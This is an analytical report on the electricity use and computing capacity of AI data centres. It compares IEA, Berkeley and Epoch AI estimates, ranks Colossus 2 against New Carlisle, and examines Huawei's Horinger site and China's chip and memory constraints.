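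Epoch AI's chip data allow a rough check. If the 6.9 million H100e in existence at the end of 2024 needed 700 watts each, AI facilities had about 12 GW of capacity then and 30 GW a year later, or about 21 GW on average. Running at 60–80% of capacity, they would have used 110 to 150 TWh in 2025. The IEA's implied figure is close to this, given how differently the two estimates were made. It is somewhat higher, perhaps because it covers whole buildings, including their ordinary servers and storage, while Epoch AI leaves out several makers' chips.

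The IEA sometimes uses a narrower definition of AI that covers only accelerated servers. In its 2025 projection, these servers' electricity use grows 30% a year to 2030 and accounts for almost half of a 530 TWh increase in data centre electricity use, which implies that they used about 65 TWh in 2024. That is a little more than half of the 113 TWh for AI-focused data centres in the same year. The server figure excludes cooling, networks and every machine without an accelerator.

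Totals for all data centres also vary between sources. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* compares the IEA's figure with a much higher one from the Energy Institute and S&P. Almost two thirds of the gap comes from cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA excludes and which uses perhaps 150 to 200 TWh. The rest is probably because S&P starts from installed capacity and has to assume how much of it is in use.

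### Berkeley's model of the United States

The most detailed public estimate for a single country comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects 649 TWh for 2030, with a range from 521 TWh if all the modelled uncertainties lower consumption to 843 TWh if they all raise it.

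Their model starts with server and chip shipments bought from market research firms. It retires AI servers after five years, estimates the average draw of each remaining server and multiplies the total for IT equipment by PUE. The average draw comes from this formula:

> average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation here means a server's average computing load over the year, including idle hours, as a share of its maximum. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for training and only 20% for inference by 2030, because operators need enough inference servers for the busiest hours. An idle AI server still draws 20% of its rated power. If a busy one draws 76%, the upper limit for average draw in the Brookhaven measurements, a training server averages 65% of its rating over the year and an inference server 31%. Half of the inference server's electricity is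 then used while it is idle.

The assumptions about inference affect the model's projections more than any others, and they have the weakest support. Industry experts told the laboratory that utilisation was much lower than the 40% assumed in its previous report, but nobody supplied measurements. Some experts also thought that idle servers might draw as much as 50% of their rated power, since operators keep them ready to respond quickly. Raising both idle power and inference utilisation to 30% increases the 2030 projection from 649 to 782 TWh with the same number of servers. By comparison, the projection falls from 649 to 578 TWh if chip shipments are 15% lower, and to 590 TWh if AI servers are retired a year earlier.

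Smith and colleagues at Berkeley agree closely with the IEA about the recent past but not about 2030. The IEA's 2025 projection implies that the United States used about 185 TWh in 2024 and will use 425 TWh in 2030, while Berkeley projects 649 TWh for 2030. Adding Berkeley's figure to the IEA's 2030 figures for China, Europe and Japan gives about 1,070 TWh, well above the IEA's total for the whole world. Berkeley had newer shipment data, which is a reason to prefer its projection, but it assumes that every custom AI chip, such as Google's TPU, goes to the United States, although Google also rents out TPUs in Europe and Asia. The true figure may well lie between the two.

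Berkeley's model separates AI servers from conventional ones. Mytton notes in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that the laboratory's previous report estimated AI servers' electricity use at 40 TWh in 2023, up from 2 TWh in 2017. In its new report, the laboratory revises the totals for past years slightly downwards. It projects that AI servers will use 55% of all US data-centre electricity in 2030, not counting the electricity used to cool them.

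### Requests for grid connections

Companies planning a large data centre usually apply for a grid connection years before they install any servers. Totals of these requests give early warning of demand but greatly overstate it. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could need 50 GW between them, which is 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand. Even if they drew half of that on average, they would use about 219 TWh a year, more than all US data centres used in 2024.

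The IEA says that not all planned data centres will be built. It used satellites to track planned on-site gas power projects for US data centres, and found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building.

The data centres that do open draw less power than their developers requested. Developers often request more capacity than they need at first and then fill the building with servers over time. They also need spare capacity for maintenance and equipment failures. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use about 50% of their connection capacity, though they say the figure is poorly documented. At that rate, the 649 TWh they give for 2030, an average of 74 GW, would require 148 GW of connections.

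Requests can also leave out some demand, because some data centres generate their own electricity. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. The total megawatts requested don't show whether the buildings will contain AI chips.

### Data-centre reporting in the European Union

The European Union is trying to replace some of these estimates with data that its Energy Efficiency Directive now obliges operators to report. The European Commission (2025) called the lack of actual consumption data a fundamental challenge.

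The reporting duty applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, according to EUDCA, the European data centre industry's association. That is enough for fewer than 400 H100s at the rated power of Nvidia's standard server, so the rules should cover every sizeable AI cluster. The first reports were due in September 2024, and operators must now report every year by 15 May. The European Commission's list of indicators includes energy consumption, power utilisation, water use, waste heat and renewable energy.

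None of those indicators distinguishes AI from other computing. The public also can't look up a single site and work out its use from the owner's business. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* explains that operators send their data to a national regulator, which passes them to the European Commission, and the Commission publishes only aggregates. The Commission itself quotes the IEA for the world total and the growth of AI.

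### Separating AI from other computing, and training from use

| Source | What it measures | AI separate from other computing? | Training separate from use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chip sales | Capacity needed by AI chips sold | Yes | No |
| IEA | Yearly consumption, worldwide | Yes, in a model | Not in its main figures |
| Smith and colleagues | Yearly consumption, United States | Yes, in a model | Only by assumption |
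| Grid connection requests | Capacity that developers ask for | No | No |
| EU reporting | Yearly consumption of sites above 500 kW | No | No |

The electricity used for training is hard to measure separately because operators can use the same chips to train a model one month and serve users the next. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power of US AI servers in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030. They took these shares from a market research firm as inputs to their own model, so the shares are not evidence of how much electricity training uses.

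The word "training" also covers different amounts of work. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development. Most of the rest went on experiments and on models they never released. If training's share were 35%, it would have used 14 of the 40 TWh that Berkeley attributed to US AI servers for 2023, enough for about 45 runs the size of Grok 4's, the largest known final run. Only a few known runs come close to that size, so a 35% share is plausible only if it includes experiments and the training of many smaller models.

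## Colossus 2, New Carlisle and the question of which is larger

A single data centre is easier to study from outside than a country's electricity use, because anyone can buy satellite images of it. In 2026, two American sites were candidates for the largest AI data centre. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, as Elon Musk's xAI has been called since it joined his rocket company, SpaceX. New Carlisle, in Indiana, belongs to Amazon and serves Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that in early November 2026 New Carlisle had about 10% more power capacity, while Colossus 2 had 36% more computing speed.

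### Colossus 2 in SpaceX's stock-market filing

The best evidence about Colossus 2 is SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before its initial public offering. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the site's original cluster, 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 MW for another cluster, and at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 MW for an expansion.

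Two conversions make the figures for the original cluster comparable with other sites:

> 110,000 × 5,000 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 278,000 H100e
>
> 210 MW × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW of IT power

Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers without the network, so it adds 14% for the network. The filing's 210 MW works out to 1.9 kW per processor, which supports this reading. A B200 chip with a TDP of 1.2 kW needs about 1.8 kW for its share of the server, which is closer to the filing's figure than the 2.1 kW it needs with the network included. If SpaceX did include the network, the site's IT power is 12% lower than Epoch AI's estimate.

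The word "processor" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia's GB200 module contains two B200 chips. SpaceX almost certainly counted single chips. If it had counted modules, the site would have twice the computing speed, but each chip would have only 955 watts for itself and its share of the server, which is less than the chip's own TDP.

Satellite images help to date each stage:

| In operation by | Chips added | Total H100e | Total IT power | IT power per H100e added |
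|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 0.86 kW |
| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 556,000 | 490 MW | 0.90 kW |
| June 2026 | 220,000 GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.82 kW |

The June 2026 site can perform 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, a little under 3% of the extrapolated world stock for September. It needs 946 MW, or 0.85 kW per H100e, which gives a hardware efficiency of 2.3 trillion operations per second per watt of IT power.

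The 110,000 GB300s add the same amount of 8-bit compute as the 110,000 GB200s but need more power, because the newer chip's higher power limit speeds up only 4-bit arithmetic. The extra 200 watts per chip would add 22 MW, but the filing shows a difference of 10 MW. Rounding could explain some of the gap, and SpaceXAI may plan for less than the maximum draw.

The June expansion seems to need 9% less power per H100e than the April cluster, although both use GB300s. This is probably because Epoch AI entered "over 400" megawatts as 400. At the April cluster's 2 kW per chip, the expansion would need 440 MW and the whole site 992 MW of IT power.

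### Power estimates from satellite images

Epoch AI was estimating the site's power from satellite images months before SpaceX's filing. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment has to remove about as much heat as the computers draw in power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 GB200 chips draws over 100 kW, around ten times what racks in other data centres commonly draw. Cooling at that density usually requires large machines outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph them.

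An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures their fans. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that Epoch AI's model uses the number and diameter of the fans and the footprint of each unit. The result can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed, which a photograph doesn't show.

The method worked well at Colossus 2. In September 2025 the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and SpaceX later reported a capacity of 210 MW for the cluster that opened there in October. By June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the site's gas turbines about 900 MW. Both figures are a little below the 946 MW derived from the filing. They suggest that the expansion had probably taken place, but Epoch AI already knew the filing's numbers when it made the comparison.

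Satellite images can also help check company claims. On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* contrasted this with satellite evidence of only 350 MW of cooling. According to Epoch AI's current timeline, the chips running that month needed 239 MW. Cooling capacity sets an upper limit on what a site can run continuously, and operators often install it before the chips.

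Turbine counts are harder to interpret. SpaceXAI put its gas turbines just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, campaign groups that sued in April 2026 believed there were 33. The state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. SpaceXAI may have added some between the counts. Some may also supply other sites, since the company argued in court that its "data centers", plural, could not function without them. Turbines in a photograph may also not be connected, and several were not in September 2025.

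Epoch AI considers chip count multiplied by server power per chip more reliable evidence of a site's IT power than cooling equipment, but companies seldom publish chip counts. Overall, it expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site listed at 1,000 MW, that means a range of roughly 710 to 1,400 MW.

Outsiders can check this work only in part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies but doesn't publish it.

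Epoch AI's own revisions are a better indication of the errors. In April 2026, a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that serves OpenAI, so Epoch AI moved the date of the site's next expansion from 1 April to late May. *AI data centers updates*, also from Epoch AI, lists Abilene, one of the best-studied sites in the world, at 421 MW of IT power until 28 October, when a revision raised it to 618 MW. Four days later, newly finished buildings brought the estimate to 824 MW, nearly double the figure before the revision.

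The projected dates have tended to be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026, including New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Based on Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power and its default PUE values, these three passed 1 GW in March, June and November.

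### New Carlisle

The cooling method doesn't work at New Carlisle because Amazon cools the servers there directly with outside air, so there are no external chillers to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead uses regulatory filings, the efficiency of Amazon's chips and third-party reports, along with satellite images to judge which buildings are finished.

The site consists of many similar buildings, at about 57 MW of IT power each for the first 16:

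| In operation by | Buildings | Total H100e | Total IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 300,000 | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | 11 | 471,000 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | 16 | 686,000 | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | 18 | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |

The first row has some outside confirmation. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. At 0.67 H100e per chip, that is 335,000 H100e, about 12% more than Epoch AI's estimate.

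The last row has no such support. In the latest satellite image, from 3 June 2026, buildings 17 and 18 had roofs, but their generators and cooling were still under construction. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running five months after its roof is complete, and it added four months for the unfinished equipment, which gave 19 October. If the two buildings were not running by then, New Carlisle had 910 MW and was smaller than Colossus 2 by both measures.

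The chips in these two buildings are uncertain too. The earlier buildings need 1.33 kW per H100e, while buildings 17 and 18 need 0.96 kW. The 14 buildings planned for 2028 also need 0.96 kW per H100e, and Epoch AI assumes they will use Trainium3, Amazon's newer chip. It probably made the same assumption for buildings 17 and 18, although it lists only Trainium2 for the site. If every building used Trainium2, the total would be about 782,000 H100e, and the ranking would not change.

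### Which site is larger

The table compares the two sites as Epoch AI listed them in early November 2026. The facility power figures use Epoch AI's default peak PUE values of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for SpaceXAI.

| | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1,112,000 H100e | 818,000 H100e | Colossus 2, by 36% |
| Efficiency (8-bit operations per second per watt of IT power) | 2.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | Colossus 2, by 49% |
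| IT power | 946 MW | 1,037 MW | New Carlisle, by 10% |
| Facility power | 1,324 MW | 1,244 MW | Colossus 2, by 6% |

The compute and IT power rankings differ because Trainium2 is less efficient than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so Amazon needs more electricity for less computing.

The lead in facility power depends on the PUE values, which nobody seems to have measured at either site. If New Carlisle's PUE is 1.2, Colossus 2 leads only if its peak PUE is above 1.32, which is plausible for a site with so many air-cooled chillers. But if Colossus 2's IT power is only the 850 MW that the visible cooling could support, its facility power is 1,190 MW and New Carlisle leads.

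The stated error is also too large to establish which site has more IT power. If each estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, the chance that New Carlisle has more IT power than Colossus 2 is about 60%. This assumes that the errors for the two sites are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

The ranking by compute is much more certain. For sites that have held the record, Epoch AI expects 80% of its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value. By the same calculation, Colossus 2 has about an 86% chance of being ahead. The true chance is probably higher, because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips it uses.

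Epoch AI's overview of its database also exists in two versions that rank the sites differently. The version with 96 data centres has the figures in the table above, while the one with 99 ranks Colossus 2 first in both power (1,246 MW) and computing capacity (1,475,000 H100e).

The version with the higher figures is probably the newer one. Both versions include Abilene's expansion of 1 November, and the changelog shows no revision to Colossus 2 between then and 6 November, so the increase most likely came later. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dates its latest update to 23 November. The size of the increase is also plausible, at about half of the expansion that Epoch AI had projected for February 2027. If the higher figures are newer, New Carlisle led in IT power for only a few weeks. Colossus 2's new lead of 20% is still small compared with the error, and has about a 70% chance of being real.

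Epoch AI's cost estimates can't settle which site is larger. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $39.3 billion for New Carlisle and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2, but both come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. It seems to have multiplied each site's power by the same typical cost, so ranking the sites by cost only repeats the ranking by power. For the same reason, the estimates give no independent evidence of which site gets more computing for its money.

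The answer also depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a site's buildings should be less than 10 km apart. Data Center Richness's *Data Centers 2026* describes a SemiAnalysis ranking topped by two groups of Google campuses, one around Omaha and the other around Columbus, Ohio. SemiAnalysis puts the Columbus group at over 1 GW, but only about half of that is for AI. Epoch AI lists Google's Columbus-area campuses separately, so none of them comes near the top of its ranking.

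A computing cluster can also extend beyond one site. Project Rainier, the cluster that includes New Carlisle, is spread across three states, according to *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). By October 2025, Anthropic's models were running on a million Trainium2 chips across the cluster, about twice as many as in Indiana alone.

Conversely, one site can serve several customers. Anthropic is the only customer at New Carlisle, whereas SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software. Any one of those three would need 74% of Colossus 2 to match Anthropic's computing speed at New Carlisle. For a developer planning a large training run, New Carlisle may therefore be the larger site in practice.

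### How fast the record has grown

New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are the latest in a series of record-holders. The table combines two of Epoch AI's datasets. It uses Epoch's later estimates for June and October 2026 but leaves out the November revision.

| Date | Most compute | Most IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, 80,000 H100e | Google Papillion, 237 MW |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, 100,000 H100e | Google Papillion, 237 MW |
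| February 2025 | Colossus 1, 200,000 H100e | Colossus 1, 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, 300,000 H100e | New Carlisle, 398 MW |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 H100e | New Carlisle, 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle, 470,000 H100e | New Carlisle, 626 MW |
| February 2026 | Meta Prometheus, 490,000 H100e | New Carlisle, 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, 690,000 H100e | New Carlisle, 910 MW |
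| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus, 760,000 H100e | New Carlisle, 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, 1,112,000 H100e | Colossus 2, 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Colossus 2, 1,112,000 H100e | New Carlisle, 1,037 MW |

In five of the eleven rows, one site holds the record for compute and another holds the record for power. Sites with Nvidia chips tend to lead on compute, and New Carlisle tends to lead on power.

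Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to both series. The compute record has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI found that the power record has doubled every ten. Converting to yearly growth and dividing one rate by the other gives the growth in efficiency:

> compute: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3-fold a year
>
> power: 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3-fold a year
>
> efficiency: 3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.4-fold a year

This is close to the 40% a year that Epoch AI reports for leading chips, but it is weak evidence for that trend because the growth rate for compute is estimated from only about ten data points. When Epoch AI varied those points at random within their likely errors, 90% of the fitted rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Dividing those limits by 2.3 gives a range for efficiency from no growth to 2.2-fold growth a year.

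The calculation is also partly circular, because Epoch AI derives the compute of most sites from their power. Only the few sites with disclosed chip counts, such as the two Colossus sites, provide independent evidence.

The two trends don't cover quite the same period either. Epoch AI published the compute trend in June 2026, before it had counted that month's expansion of Colossus 2, but the September power trend includes the expansion. Adding Colossus 2 to the compute series raises its growth to about 3.4-fold a year and the implied growth in efficiency to about 1.5-fold.

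Efficiency at the record sites improved unevenly. Colossus 1 needed 1.39 kW per H100e in February 2025. New Carlisle, which held both records 13 months later, needed 1.33 kW, only slightly less. Colossus 2 then lowered the figure to 0.85 kW because it uses Blackwell chips. A trend line through these points reflects which company held the record at least as much as it reflects progress in hardware.

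*Trends in AI Supercomputers* provides a longer comparison, with data on more than 500 computing clusters from 2019 to 2025:

| | Clusters, 2019–2025 | Largest sites, from August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, yearly growth | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Power, yearly growth | 2.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Implied efficiency, yearly growth | 1.25-fold | 1.4-fold |

Compute and power both grew faster in the more recent period. The study uses 16-bit speeds and the site data 8-bit speeds, but this explains little of the faster growth, because the A100, H100 and B200 are all twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The starting date, August 2024, matters more, because that is when the investment boom that followed ChatGPT began to produce finished data centres. The gap in efficiency growth is too small to be meaningful, given the uncertainty in the site data.

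Comparing only the first and last record-holders gives a still lower growth rate for power. In January 2019, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity was Summit, a US government machine, at 13 MW. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at 280 MW, a 22-fold increase in about six years, or roughly 1.7-fold a year. The fitted trend is more reliable because this comparison depends heavily on two machines.

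The records could also be too low, because Epoch AI's database is incomplete. It covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026 and an estimated 44% by September. Epoch AI has looked for the largest sites first, so it probably hasn't missed many record-holders, but it says it may have missed a large site outside the United States.

Growth will probably slow over the next two years. The largest site under construction by planned power is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Reaching that level from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW requires growth of only about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI expected in June 2026 that no site would clearly surpass Colossus 2 in compute until the second half of 2027, when two very large sites, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta Hyperion, would return growth to the trend. It has since cut its projection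 for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, well below the trend.

Future sites could still exceed these plans, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started. Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 946 MW in less than 16 months, so a company that breaks ground in early 2027 could set a record in 2028.

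## The power and compute of Huawei's Horinger data centre

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site is far too small to hold either record, but it looks much larger when measured by power than by compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, puts it at 81,000 H100e, 170 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

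| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger relative to Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion | 18% |
| IT power per H100e | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW | 2.5 times |

Epoch AI seems to have calculated the $6.4 billion cost from the site's power, using the same typical cost per gigawatt as for the American sites. The figure is therefore not evidence of what Huawei actually spent.

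### How Epoch AI estimated the power and the chips

Epoch AI estimates the data centre's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of this work, four buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW, and three are in operation. Epoch AI judges whether a building is running by looking for vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and the coloured traces that moving fans leave in the images.

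Epoch AI then multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the development zone around the site. This gives 217 MW for the four buildings, in line with the 216 MW Epoch AI projects once the fourth opens. The 76% is an average across the zone's dozens of data centre projects. If Huawei's three working buildings were full, they would need about 225 MW instead of 170 MW.

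Epoch AI compared its estimate with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Both also have to power the cooling, so at Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 they could support 217 MW and 164 MW of IT power. If they serve all four buildings, the substation figure is close to the estimate and the generator figure is about a quarter below it.

The evidence for the chips is weaker. Xataka reports about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B chips, which Epoch AI inferred from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. Sales show which models were available, but not how many went to Horinger. Epoch AI probably calculated the number of chips by dividing each building's power by a fixed amount per chip, about 1.5 to 1.6 kW for a 910C. That would explain why every building opened so far needs 2.0 to 2.2 kW per H100e.

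An error in the cooling estimate hardly affects the ratio of power to compute if the compute was itself estimated from the power. If the true power were 1.4 times higher or lower, Epoch AI's usual margin, the site would have between 58,000 and 113,000 H100e, or 5% to 10% of Colossus 2's compute, but would still need 2.1 kW per H100e. If the number of chips were known independently, the same error in power could put the ratio anywhere between 1.5 and 2.9 kW per H100e.

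An error in the power per chip does change the ratio. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch believes uses only 910Cs, has 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, or 1.8 kW per H100e. At that rate, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 95,000 H100e. The mix of 910Bs and 910Cs matters less, because the 910B does only 12% less 16-bit computing per watt of TDP than the 910C, calculated from the ratings in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

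Those ratings also explain much of the gap with Colossus 2. A 910C has the same 700-watt TDP as an H100 but only 76% of its speed, so the chips alone need 0.92 kW per H100e, compared with about 0.53 kW for the mix of Blackwell chips at Colossus 2. This difference accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the 2.5-fold gap. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from the servers and network, for which Huawei's figures are harder to check.

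The gap in delivered compute may be even larger. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, rather than the 76% its rating implies. On that basis, Horinger would match the performance of roughly 65,000 H100s.

### Why the next building looks less efficient

Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 104,000 H100e and 216 MW in December 2026, then 141,000 H100e and 351 MW in February 2028. Between those dates, power would grow by 63% but compute by only 36%.

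| Addition | H100e added | IT power added | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building 1, June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW | 2.2 kW |
| Building 4, May 2026 | 22,000 | 45 MW | 2.0 kW |
| Building 5, August 2026 | 40,000 | 83 MW | 2.1 kW |
| Building 2, December 2026 (projected) | 23,000 | 46 MW | 2.0 kW |
| Building 6, February 2028 (projected) | 37,000 | 135 MW | 3.6 kW |

Building 6 was still under construction in August 2026, so Epoch AI started from the chips. The building can reportedly hold 100,000 of them and will use Huawei's Ascend 950 generation. Epoch AI assumes the version called 950DT and again applies the 76% occupancy rate:

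> 100,000 × 0.76 = 76,000 chips
>
> 76,000 × 1,000 trillion ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 38,000 H100e
>
> 135 MW ÷ 76,000 ≈ 1.8 kW per chip

The second line is close to the projection's 37,000 H100e. Compared with the 910C, each new chip counts for a third less compute and needs about 15% more power. On a log scale, the lower 8-bit rating accounts for roughly three quarters of the worsening in the ratio of compute to power, and the higher power accounts for most of the rest. The change of method matters mainly because nobody can yet check the 1.8 kW against finished cooling equipment. An error in the chip count would change compute and power together.

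A newer Huawei chip can have a lower rating than an older one because it is smaller. According to Epoch AI's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia, many 910C processors came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, a less advanced Chinese rival. Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably shrank each of the chip's two pieces from about 665 to 400 square millimetres to get more working ones. Speed per square millimetre rose by about 10%.

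The 950DT also has more memory bandwidth than the 910C, at 4 TB/s compared with 3.2 TB/s. By that measure, Building 6 would be slightly more efficient than the existing buildings, with about 2.3 TB/s per kilowatt instead of 2.1. Memory bandwidth often limits the speed of inference, and TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of these chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and none for training. The 3.6 kW figure is a fair measure of the power needed for arithmetic, but it understates the chip's efficiency for inference, its likely use.

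### China by each gauge

China looks very well placed if judged by power alone. Data centres near Horinger pay about 0.36 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour, a local official told the news agency EFE in a report carried by ABC Color, *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). The average temperature of 6.7 °C also keeps cooling costs down. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes a site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia that is due to have up to 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, partly supplied by its own wind farms. The developer built the first 120 MW in under a year, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it cost a fifth as much as comparable US projects.

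That campus would have almost as much IT power as Stargate Abilene. It would hold about 445,000 H100e if filled with 910Cs at the rate Epoch AI assumes for the VNET site, while the same power could run around 900,000 H100e of Nvidia's B300s, a difference that a ranking by megawatts would not show.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had earlier estimated about 75% and 15% from known computing clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such cluster data as a lower bound for China because so little is public there. Customs records avoid that problem because they don't depend on locating data centres.

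Chip counts miss smuggled chips, which aren't declared, so analysts have to estimate those separately. A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only hardware moved into China, not the computing that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally allow. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, includes remote access and gives an estimate of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

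China's prospects look worst when measured by hardware efficiency. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country, and SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Blablová and Rahman found in July 2025 that the gap between the best Western and Chinese chips, measured at 16 bits, had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. At 8 bits, the gap between the B300 and the smaller 950 is now fivefold. Part of the earlier progress depended on silicon from TSMC, which Huawei obtained in violation of the export controls.

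### Whether cheap power can make up for inefficient chips

A country with plenty of electricity can make up for slower chips by linking more of them and accepting the higher power consumption. Huawei does this with the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks. Optical cables between the racks let all the chips exchange data at full speed, as the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can.

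Huawei's CloudMatrix is rated at about 289 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, 1.6 times the rating of Nvidia's GB200 rack. It would draw 525 to 600 kW at the power per chip that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Horinger and the VNET site. The Nvidia rack draws about 156 kW at Colossus 2's power per chip, so Huawei's system needs 3.4 to 3.8 times as much power.

At local electricity prices this is affordable. If Horinger were as efficient as Colossus 2, it could provide its present compute with about 69 MW instead of 170. At full draw, and with a PUE of 1.4, the extra 101 MW costs about $62 million a year:

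> 101 MW × 1.4 × 8,760 hours × $0.05 per kilowatt-hour ≈ $62 million

That is 1% of the site's estimated capital cost. Even if the real cost of building Horinger were half the estimate, electricity would still be a minor expense, so the argument for cheap power is sound as far as the electricity bill is concerned.

The CloudMatrix also needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack, and Huawei can't make enough of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's production for the full year would provide less compute than Colossus 2 had in June. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips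 supply*.

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it with data. Epoch AI builds up its estimate of Huawei's output from the memory available for each model:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025 |
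| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 chips would take half of the year's 950DTs, and TechNode notes that the schedule depends on Huawei's production. DeepSeek's site is eventually meant to draw around a gigawatt. At Horinger's projected 1.8 kW per chip, the order would use less than 300 MW, so the site is likely to have power available before it has the chips to use it.

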